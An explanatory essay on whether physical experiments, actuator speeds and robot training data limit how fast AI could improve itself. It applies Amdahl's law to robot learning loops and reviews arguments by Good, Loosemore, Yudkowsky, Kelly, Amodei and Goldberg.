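# Physical and learning-time limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and what copying trained models changes

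## The argument that the physical world sets the pace

Takeoff speed usually means how quickly artificial intelligence would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff mostly reason that AI could do the work of improving AI, and that computers are fast. A common reason to expect a slower one is that part of this work may depend on physical processes, such as metal bending or crystals growing, that faster computers don't speed up.

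The case for speed goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He had sketched a rougher version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

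*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good only implied that the process can repeat, with one AI system building a second, the second building a third, and each being better at building than the last. Self-improvement is any case in which an AI system's work makes that system or its successor more capable. It is recursive only if each gain also makes the next improvement easier or larger. For example, if an AI model helps an engineer fix the code used to train its successor, that is self-improvement. It becomes recursive if the successor is then better at this kind of help. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the term "soft self-improvement" to describe coding agents that make engineers much more productive, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

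Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, left largely open how fast AI would have to improve itself to count as an "explosion", Good's word. They described a passage that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-comparable AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, specified a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level, and would count even a century-long rise as an explosion of sorts. But he also pointed out that society would experience a first human-level system very differently if it doubled its intelligence in five years rather than two months, since governments and companies could adapt to the slower one. A physical limit would therefore matter a good deal even if it only slowed self-improvement.

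### A robot arm and a pin

An embodied system is an AI system that senses and acts through a physical body. One example is a robot arm that has to push a metal pin into a hole only slightly wider than the pin. The system consists of the arm, its camera, its force sensor and the software that runs them together. Humanoid robots and self-driving cars are embodied systems too.

The arm's policy is the learned controller that turns camera images, joint angles and force readings into the next motor command. It is usually a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. A computer can copy weights exactly, so a second arm of the same build can, unlike a human apprentice, start with the benefit of all the first arm's practice.

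One way to train the policy is to have a person steer the arm and train the network to imitate the recorded movements. Another is to let the arm try the task itself, scoring each attempt 1 if the pin goes in and 0 if it does not. Each trial consists of an attempt and a reset, which returns the scene to its starting state. Somebody or something has to pull the pin out, and somebody has to fetch it if it has rolled under the bench. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that every trial on real hardware takes time and supervision, wears the equipment, and requires this reset. After a number of trials, a training program adjusts the weights to make the movements that worked more likely, and the next trials use the new weights.

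This kind of practice can work very well. Luo and colleagues report results for HIL-SERL, a method in which a robot practises on hardware while a person steps in to correct it. The resulting policy pushed a computer memory module into its slot in all 100 trials, taking 4.8 seconds a cycle. A policy that had learned by imitating an expert's corrections succeeded in 29 percent of trials and took 8.3 seconds a cycle. Machines can therefore learn physical skills by practising, but the hours of practice required are a problem.

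The arm can also practise in simulation. A simulator is a program that calculates how the arm, the pin and the hole would move, and a computer can run many simulated arms at once and return each to its starting position instantly. But simulators reproduce contact and motion only approximately (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Improves the Robot?*), and pushing a tight pin into a hole depends almost entirely on contact. When a policy trained in simulation performs worse on a real machine, engineers call the loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

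### The argument, premise by premise

Loosemore met the argument in a list that the futurist Anders Sandberg had posted to a mailing list. Sandberg asked what limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself and offered seven candidates, one of which was the gathering of empirical information by experiment and by interaction with an environment. Loosemore gave the example of an AI that wants to run on faster hardware. It would have to set up a laboratory and gather new data, and some of the experiments might be slow. Spelled out, the reasoning is this:

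1. Some abilities that an AI needs for further improvement, or some tests of those abilities, require physical action.
2. Nobody can speed up physical action as they can speed up computing.
3. Learning takes many actions, and some of them must wait for the results of earlier ones.

Therefore, physical time caps the pace of self-improvement.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for the arm, because even a policy trained entirely in a simulator must be tried on a real hole before anyone knows whether it works. The premise is much more contestable for AI progress as a whole, since much AI research consists of writing and running code. Luo and colleagues draw the same contrast between programs that rewrite their own code, which can check each new version with an executable test, and robots, whose outcomes must be checked by sensors, humans or learned detectors, any of which can be wrong.

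The second premise is that faster computing doesn't change how physical objects behave. A faster chip computes the next motor command sooner, but the pin still has mass, and a robot arm that pushes it in too fast will bend it. Physical trials also have lasting effects. The gripper is slightly more worn at the five-hundredth trial than at the first. Luo and colleagues observe that an engineer can often restore a digital system to an earlier snapshot, but a damaged object stays damaged after the software rolls back.

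Premise 3 makes one claim about quantity and another about order. The quantity comes partly from noise. Zhou and colleagues stress that judging any change to a robot takes repeated trials, because outcomes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the old policy inserts the pin 80 percent of the time and a new one 85 percent. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each policy needs about 460 trials, which take nearly four hours per policy at half a minute a trial.

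The claim about order matters more to the argument, though it is easier to overlook. The arm cannot practise freeing a pin that has jammed halfway until its policy is good enough to get a pin halfway in, and what it should try next depends on what it learned from the last attempts. Extra machines cannot shorten this kind of time, called serial time, because each step needs the result of the one before. Without serial time, the only limit would be money, since anyone with enough of it could buy more arms.

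There are two main replies. First, the arm can do most of its practice in simulation, at the speed of a computer. Second, copying can spread the learning over many bodies. A hundred arms that run the same weights and pool their experience gather as much in an hour as one arm gathers in a hundred hours. In 1962, Good imagined something similar to the second approach, with robots whose "brains" would probably sit in central machines in constant communication with their "bodies".

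### How a small slow part limits the whole

The word "caps" in the conclusion has an exact counterpart in computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued against the idea that engineers could make computers much faster by joining many processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers of the time executed went on housekeeping, the management of data, and this work appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought that engineers might halve that share in a special-purpose machine but could hardly cut it to a third. Extra processors would then raise throughput five to seven times at most, however many there were. His paper contains no formula, but the rule that now carries his name is short:

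speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the original time that nobody can speed up, and N is the factor by which the rest gets faster. As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero, and the overall speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. If s is 20 percent, as in Amdahl's case where housekeeping is halved, the limit is a factor of 5.

In a hypothetical example, one round of improvement for the arm might take 100 hours, with 90 spent on computing (training the network, analysing failures, designing the next version) and 10 on physical trials, so s = 0.1. Computers ten times as fast would cut the round to 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. Computers a hundred times as fast would cut it to 10.9 hours, a speed-up of 9.2, and with computers a thousand times as fast the speed-up would still be only 9.9. Faster computers don't shorten the 10 hours of physical trials, so the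 speed-up can never exceed 10.

The trials take up a tenth of the round at the start, so a team working at that pace would hardly think of the robot as its bottleneck. Their share rises to more than half after the first tenfold gain in computing and to 92 percent after a hundredfold gain.

That is a problem for Loosemore's main answer to the argument. He observed that companies complain about scarce and expensive research staff, but never about nature being too slow. He reasoned that laboratories were unlikely to have run out of scientists and hit the physical limit on experiments at the same moment, so the physical limit must still be some way off. The observation seems right, but it suggests only that s is small at present. For a thousandfold speed-up, the upper end of his range, s would have to be below 0.001, which means less than six minutes of physical work in the 100-hour round. We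 can't tell from complaints about hiring whether s is 0.001 or 0.1. Loosemore also suggested that a system 1,000 times above human level might deliver a thousand years of science in one year, provided that the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

His better reply was that s may not be fixed. A cleverer experimenter might find a quick substitute for an experiment that seems slow by nature, such as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. This is plausible for some experiments, but Loosemore conceded that nobody can fully know in advance how far such substitution can go.

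Simulation and copying also work by changing s. If simulation replaced half of the arm's physical trials, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 20. Copying the model to more arms can raise it further. Suppose the ten hours consist of 1,200 half-minute trials in 20 batches of 60, and each batch has to wait for weights trained on the batch before. Sixty arms finish each batch in half a minute and all twenty in ten minutes, which raises the ceiling to 600. A sixty-first arm adds nothing, because the remaining ten minutes are serial time. These figures are made up, but they show why the total number of trials can be a badly misleading guide to the limit in real robot learning. That limit depends on how many steps must follow one another and how long each step takes.

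A well-known limitation of Amdahl's law is that it assumes a job of fixed size and considers only how soon it finishes. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The serial share in those programs was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. The fixed-size assumption explains the gap. Gustafson noted that people who get a bigger computer hardly ever run the same job on it. They run a finer and larger calculation in about the same time, and the serial part does not grow with it.

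The same could happen at the bench. With vastly faster computers, the team might examine a thousand times as many candidate policies between batches of trials and have the arm try only the best. A round would still take at least ten hours, but it might achieve more. So the three premises, if true, set a minimum generation time (the time one full round of the loop takes), but they don't limit how much each round can gain. Capping the pace of improvement also requires a limit on that gain. Such a limit is easy to believe in for the pin, because a few hundred trials contain only so much information about friction in one particular hole, and at some point further computation can't extract any more.

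## How fast machines can sense and act

The second premise, that nobody can speed up physical action as they can speed up computing, covers several largely unrelated limits. Some come from physics and hold for any machine. Others come from the motors, cameras and grippers that engineers currently build, or from the rates at which materials and living cells change. Most of these limits apply to a single movement of the robot arm.

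### One cycle of sensing, deciding and acting

The arm repeats the same cycle many times a second. A sensor takes a reading, the policy turns it into a motor command, the motors push, the pin moves or sticks, and the next reading records the result. Faster chips shorten only the step in which the policy computes the command.

A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds between them, so if the pin slips just after one image, the policy can't react until the next. This is mostly a limit of today's equipment. Force sensors that report a thousand times a second are common, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, already mentioned cameras that work in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. Physics still constrains camera speed, since a shorter exposure collects less light.

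The computing delay includes the time signals spend travelling. If a central machine controls the arm from 1,000 kilometres away, as Good's might have, light in an optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to make the round trip, a delay that a faster chip can't shorten. Computing is also a physical process, as Sandberg (2018) points out, so a computer can't run faster than matter can change state. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to reach a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one joule that is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ seconds, far less time than existing chips need to change state.

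Moving the arm is much slower. The quickest way to move a mass m over a distance d with a force of at most F is to push as hard as possible for half the distance and brake as hard as possible for the other half, which takes

t = 2 √(m d / F)

If a robot arm's moving parts weigh 5 kilograms and its motors can push with 50 newtons, a 40-centimetre swing that starts and ends at rest takes at least 0.4 seconds. The swing's speed rises only with the square root of the force, so a hundred times the force makes it ten times as fast. A thousandfold speed-up would take a million times the force, or 50 million newtons. That is more than the Saturn V moon rocket produced at lift-off and far more than the arm could withstand.

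The arm must move more slowly over the last two centimetres, where the pin enters the hole. When the arm hits something, its kinetic energy compresses the parts in contact, and the force peaks at v√(km), where v is the speed at contact, k is the stiffness of the parts that compress, and m is the moving mass. If the stiffness is 100,000 newtons per metre and the pin bends above 20 newtons, the arm can go no faster than 2.8 centimetres a second. The last two centimetres then take 0.7 seconds, longer than the 40-centimetre swing before them.

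Better machines would help a lot here. The force peaks about 11 milliseconds after contact, so a camera that takes 30 images a second will usually miss the peak. A touch sensor that reports every millisecond gives the motors time to back off. A robot with poor touch sensing therefore has to move slowly towards anything it might break. A softer wrist that gives a hundred times more easily also raises the safe speed tenfold, although the arm then holds the pin less precisely.

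It is often hard to tell in advance how much of a robot's slowness is due to physics. In Luo and colleagues' memory-module experiment, one policy took 4.8 seconds per cycle and another took 8.3. At least 3.5 of the slower policy's 8.3 seconds were therefore due to poor control rather than to mass or motor force.

### Nine minutes of thinking, one of acting

Suppose that a task consists of nine minutes of thinking and one minute of acting. The proportions are those of the 100-hour round of improvement, so thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole task only 9.9 times faster, and further speed adds almost nothing. But Amdahl's law applies just as well to gains in acting:

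| Speed of thinking | Acting at today's speed | Acting 2 times faster | Acting 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's speed | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 19.6 | 92 |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The entries give the speed-up of the whole task. At today's speed of thinking, a hand that moves ten times as fast saves 54 seconds of a ten-minute task, and few people would pay much for that. Once thinking is a thousand times faster, the same hand finishes the whole task about nine times faster than the slower hand would.

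Yudkowsky based a reply on this shift. He granted that sensors and manipulators have improved more slowly than computers, and that if both trends continued, fast-thinking researchers would soon be waiting for clumsy robotic hands. But he argued that nobody has had a strong reason to build much faster hands while slow human brains do the research, and that people will invest in improving robotic hands if those become the bottleneck. He noted that most laboratories close overnight so their staff can sleep, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their instruments' time. He concluded that most research is not limited by its instruments.

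The point about investment seems right to me as economics, but closing hours are weaker evidence than they look, at least in biology, because a laboratory's incubators keep running when it closes for the night.

 

Yudkowsky also raised a difficulty for his own reply. Better hands and sensors take far longer to build than better software, so building them could still hold an AI back over short periods. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new neutrons on average, but 0.6 percent of these came late, from the decay of fission products. The reaction would have died out without the late neutrons, so it could grow only at their pace and doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had reached 1.0006 alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small share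 of slow steps can therefore make growth about a thousand times slower, but only if the fast steps can't sustain growth by themselves. An AI that could keep improving through software alone would not be limited by the time needed to build better hands and sensors.

### Smaller machines move faster

Engineers can also reduce the time a movement takes by building a smaller machine. If every dimension of a machine's arm shrinks to a tenth, its mass falls to a thousandth. The force its parts can bear is proportional to their cross-sectional area, so it falls only to a hundredth. The smaller arm can therefore accelerate ten times as hard over a tenth of the distance, and it finishes its stroke in a tenth of the time, though its speed in metres per second stays the same.

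Schönenberger's 2002 physics lecture at the University of Basel, *What can we learn from scaling?*, derives the same rule for vibrations. Frequency is proportional to √(k/m). Stiffness k is proportional to length L, and mass m to L³, so frequency is proportional to 1/L. The engineer K. Eric Drexler applied such rules to molecular-sized machines in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and his book *Nanosystems* (1992). According to *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, teaching notes that draw on the book, a motion that takes one second in an everyday machine would take about a billionth of a second at the nanometre scale.

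Taken literally, then, premise 2 is false, because people can speed up physical action enormously if it can happen at a small enough scale. But this often doesn't help. A tenth-size arm pushes with a hundredth of the force but still has to handle a full-size pin. Friction can also cancel the gain. Schönenberger shows that where fluid drag limits speed, speed falls in proportion to size, so a smaller machine takes just as long for each stroke. Small parts may also wear out faster. By the simple scaling rules, a part that lasts a year at everyday size would last about 30 milliseconds at the nanometre scale. According to the teaching notes, friction behaves differently at that scale, so this figure may be far too low, and all these rules fail once quantum effects dominate.

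### Processes that take a fixed time

Living cells are tiny and their chemistry is quick, but growing a large number of them takes many rounds of division. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under good conditions, so one cell takes about ten hours to become a billion. Many human cell lines divide about once a day, so a millionfold increase takes nearly three weeks.

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months or more, he writes, and experiments on people often take years.

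Some of these times can be shortened. An experimenter who starts with a thousand cells instead of one skips about ten rounds of division. But observing whether a treatment still works in mice after six months takes at least six months. An early sign in the blood might predict the result, but researchers would first have to run the slow experiment to find out whether the sign is reliable.

### "Thinkism" and the speed of the outside world

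Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, based a well-known objection on such waiting times in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He thought that people who expect more confuse intelligence with work, and he called the idea that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that no amount of reading would reveal how a cell ages, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet and the experiments take calendar time. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run fast, but someone has to check it against real cells, which are slower.

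This argument works well against the scenario Kelly was attacking, in which an AI cracks protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins by email and has nanotechnology within days, but it is much weaker against a fast takeoff in general. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science but never estimated by how much. Everything he wrote about experiments is compatible with AI producing a century of progress in biology in ten years, and that pace would not support his advice to readers to relax.

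Amodei imagines an AI that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. His list of factors that would still limit it starts with the "speed of the outside world" and includes missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and physical laws. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time, as does work with hardware and materials, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones. A project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce.

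But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace experiments on live animals. He also guesses that more and better researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times faster. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which he thinks was held up by the lack of an idea rather than the time needed for experiments. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind it, which later turned out to be part of an immune system, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use that system to edit genes.

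A tenfold rate of discovery wouldn't require experiments to run ten times as fast. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time, with each taking as long as before. The tenfold figure is a guess by the head of a company that sells AI, and CRISPR may not be typical. Still, he makes a good case that a field could progress much faster even if each experiment takes a minimum time. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought him too cautious, and doubted that anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks.

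### What a fast mind could do while it waits

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which he imagines a copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but physical events would seem slow to it. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would watch the cup fall towards the carpet for several hours. A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be closer. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, adds that such a mind might cope by living in a virtual world or by being very small, which would help because of the scaling rules.

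In an afternoon, the fast mind Bostrom describes would have about four and a half years of thinking time. That could be enough for a thesis in mathematics, but a thesis in cell biology would still have to wait weeks for its cultures. An insertion that takes the robot arm five seconds would seem to this mind to last 14 hours, but takeoff speed is measured in calendar time, in which the insertion still takes five seconds.

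How much the 14 hours help depends on what it could do with them. Yudkowsky proposed imagining a fast mind as a whole civilisation in a locked box with slow internet access, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue. The civilisation draws every possible inference from each observation and plans the quickest route to better tools. The pin shows why this might work. A score of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, but a force sensor that reports a thousand times a second records 5,000 readings during the same five-second attempt. Those readings may well show where the pin caught and at what angle.

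More thought can also improve the choice of experiments. Finding the highest safe speed among 1,024 settings may need a thousand trials if every setting is tested in turn, but only ten if each trial tests the middle of the remaining range and the results are free of noise. This saves a great deal of robot time, but the ten trials must run one after another, so some serial time remains.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that a fast civilisation could avoid some tests by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. This quickly gets harder as the number of open questions grows. Ten guesses cover the possible answers to about three yes-or-no questions, but twenty such questions have more than a million combinations of answers.

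Yudkowsky once claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous reply by a computer scientist, makes two objections. The first is that any set of data supports only so many conclusions, however clever the reader. If someone mentions three siblings and gives the sex of two, nobody can deduce the sex of the third. The second is that even when the data contain the answer, working it out can take an impossible amount of computing. The first objection seems decisive if the claim is that the frames would confirm the theory. Three frames give one rough figure for the apple's acceleration, and Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by only about one part in a billion for an apple near the ground. A mind that already knew a lot of physics could do better, as the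 reply concedes, but it would first have had to acquire that knowledge.

Protein structure offers a closer test. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that if pure thought could predict how proteins fold, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict many structures with high accuracy, often within minutes or hours, where laboratory work can take months or years. The existing data therefore contained far more than biologists had extracted. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do that later work, so this doesn't refute him. To find out what a newly designed protein does in a cell, biologists still have to make it and grow the cells.

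## How much experience a physical skill takes

According to premise 3, learning takes many actions. For the robot arm, "many" could mean two hours of practice or several months, depending largely on what its network has learned before practice begins. If the network's weights are random, the arm's first movements are little more than twitches. If the arm starts from a pretrained model, one already trained on other material such as photographs or recordings of other robots, it can recognise a pin and reach for it. An arm that already inserts pins well may only have to adjust to a slightly tighter hole.

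The amount of practice people need varies similarly. Infants learning to walk come closest to learning from nothing, although evolution and months of crawling have prepared them. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), the psychologist Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants of 12 to 19 months at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At six active hours a day, an infant would take about 14,000 steps and fall 100 times daily, and would take about 2.5 million steps in half a year. Learner drivers in Britain need far less practice, about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice by the usual official estimate, but they already have at least 17 years of experience seeing and moving. Adjusting a known skill is quicker still. People who throw balls at a target while wearing prism glasses, which shift the view sideways, miss at first and usually recover their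 aim within a few dozen throws.

Robots don't always need longer than people to learn a physical skill, and learning one from nothing doesn't have to take months. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues at Berkeley laid a four-legged robot on its back, controlled by an untrained network. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, and when they started pushing it, it adapted within ten minutes. Walking on four legs is easier than walking on two, though, and the robot only had to cross a flat floor.

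### Learning to grasp, 2015 to 2018

Robots' reputation as slow learners comes largely from a few grasping experiments. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot grab at objects on a cluttered table for 700 hours, at eight to ten hours a day, for a total of about 50,000 tries. Its success rate was 8 percent with random grasps and 38 percent with grasps chosen by the trained network. Even this robot had a head start, because part of its network came from one trained to recognise photographs.

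Google's researchers then used more robots. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months with between 6 and 14 arms. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) collected 580,000 grasps in four months with seven arms. Their policy learned from a score of 1 or 0 for each attempt and picked up 87 percent of objects it had never seen. After training on another 28,000 grasps as the robots made them, it picked up 96 percent.

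The seven robot arms worked for a total of about 800 hours over the four months, or 114 hours each. Running around the clock, they would have finished the same work in less than five days.

The number of grasps needed also depends on the training method. Kalashnikov and colleagues compared the 2016 method with their own, QT-Opt. The older method, trained on 900,000 grasps, succeeded in 78 percent of attempts, well below what QT-Opt achieved with fewer grasps. QT-Opt's last 28,000 grasps, less than 5 percent of its data, removed more than two thirds of its remaining failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues think that practising with the current policy quickly exposed grasps that the policy wrongly rated as likely to succeed.

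Learning more skills took more time. Hausman and Chebotar (2021) report in *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that training a single task could take thousands of robot-hours, and that the data for *MT-Opt*, a Google system that learned several picking and placing skills together, came to 9,600 robot-hours. In Google Research's *Robotic deep RL at scale* (2023), 23 robots sorted waste in office buildings over two years, even though they had a head start from simulation.

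### Starting from what a network already knows

Much shorter times are now common for narrow tasks. HIL-SERL, the method behind the memory-module policy, needed 1 to 2.5 hours of practice for most of its tasks, its developers reported in 2024. The robot started with a couple of dozen human demonstrations and a vision network pretrained on photographs.

That is several hundred times less than QT-Opt's 800 hours, but QT-Opt had the harder task. It had to pick up unfamiliar objects from a jumble, whereas HIL-SERL had to put one kind of module into one kind of slot. Nobody has measured how much of the reduction comes from the better start and how much from the easier task.

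Physical Intelligence starts from a much broader base of data. Its first general model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data that the company collected in a year, according to the blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. In November 2025 the company introduced RECAP, a training method that Luo and colleagues describe as learning from experience in use and from expert corrections. A second network learns to predict how well an attempt is going, and the policy learns to prefer actions that improved the attempt's prospects. The company reported that hundreds of attempts per task more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures, and that one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

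Pretraining still requires the 10,000 hours, but they are shared among the skills the model later learns. That comes to 100 hours per skill if it learns 100 skills, and one hour per skill if it learns 10,000. The saving depends on how much of the earlier experience is useful for the new skill. A result from Weave, a robot maker and customer of Physical Intelligence, suggests that this overlap matters. In a report published by Physical Intelligence, Weave found that adding its own data to the pretraining reduced missed grasps by 42 percent and human interventions by half. Neither company is neutral, but the result is plausible because the pretraining then included some practice at the job Weave's robots do.

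### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks this kind of pretraining has hardly begun. In a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, he compared the data used to train language models with the data available for robots. He repeated the argument in a January 2026 interview, published as Goldberg and Euchner's *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

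He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. The largest set of recordings from robots controlled remotely by people contains about one year of data, which took slightly less than a year to collect. He concludes that, at that rate, robots would have as much data as ChatGPT in 100,000 years.

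The editorial doesn't state the reading rate. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit. At that rate, someone who never slept would read 205 million tokens a year and would need 73,000 years to read the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. Text alone gives roughly Goldberg's figure, and he counted only text in an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). He added there that robots would probably need more data than chatbots because their task is harder.

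One weakness is that an hour of reading and an hour of robot recording have only their length in common, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how one is converted into the other. The reader takes in 6.5 tokens a second. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* counts ten for a robot, one for each camera image, because successive images are so alike. At that rate, a robot would take over 6,000 years to collect the 2 trillion tokens behind Llama 2, an older and smaller model. Its estimate rises to 70,000 years after allowing for breaks and useless data.

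But as the post concedes, a network turns each image into hundreds of tokens. At 200 tokens per image, the robot records 2,000 a second, and Goldberg's 100,000 years shrink to about 325. That count surely overstates how much new information the robot records, since an arm waiting in front of a pin records almost the same image over and over. No one knows what number between 1 and 200 is right, and this choice alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

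Goldberg's "current" rate of collection was also out of date within months. In November 2025 the startup Generalist AI announced that it had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is 31 years of data, with about 60 more added each year. At a constant rate it would take some 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data, but if the rate doubled annually it would take about ten. Such growth may not last, and the blog post estimates that a year with 1,000 robots costs about a billion dollars. The post gets its 70,000 years down to 0.7 only by also assuming that simulation and human video each multiply the data tenfold.

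By the age of 20, a person has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, less than half the hours Generalist AI says it has recorded. Yet no robot is as dexterous as a 20-year-old, so a shortage of hours can't fully explain the gap. People also learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a language model is trained on. The 100,000-year figure reflects how much data one current training method uses on text, and robots may need more or less.

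Finally, Goldberg's comparison of robots with language models overlooks that robots can start from such models. π0 and similar policies are built on pretrained vision-language models, so their weights already contain much of what can be learned from those 100,000 years before the robot moves an arm. This includes what a cup looks like and that it might break. But the pretrained weights lack the connection between images and motor commands.

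Video might supply some of that. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it by Goldberg's count, and many of the videos show people using their hands. But he points out that recovering exact three-dimensional movements from a flat picture is very hard, and that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot holds a glass of water or drops it. This is a much better argument than the 100,000-year figure, because it explains why the huge amount of existing video has not solved the problem.

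### Whether more data is enough

*Science Robotics* published Goldberg's editorial alongside a debate he moderated, Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues' *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025). Two of the speakers, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, defended relying on data. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus argued that clean physical models stop working outside controlled settings, and that nobody can write down first principles for folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand.

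Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems without models may work "until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard stressed that robot data is scarce and that physical tasks vary endlessly. The two sides were closer than the debate's title suggests. Tedrake thinks robots will probably need both data and models, and Goldberg accepts that learning from data will win eventually. For now, Goldberg advises using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, and letting them collect data while they work. Waymo's cars do this, and so do the package sorters made by Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. Sergey Levine, who worked on the two Google grasping experiments and co-founded Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic about the timing. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will run households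 by themselves.

The few scaling measurements available give qualified support to the data side. Generalist AI reported that its model's error in predicting movements fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same proportion. But a model that predicts movements better may not complete more tasks, and the company measured its own model. Fanqi Lin and colleagues, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), measured how well robots performed in places they had never seen. Performance followed roughly a power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data, while further demonstrations in the same environment soon added little. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data for robots to succeed about 90 percent of the time on two tasks.

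Hours are therefore a poor measure of experience. Ambi's machines have recorded 22 years of data, many times more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but all of it comes from sorting packages. A robot would probably learn very little from it about pushing in a pin.

Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks most of the data for humanoids is the wrong kind. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train humanoids on video of people at work, which does not record what their fingertips feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips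 are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops a match and takes four times as long.

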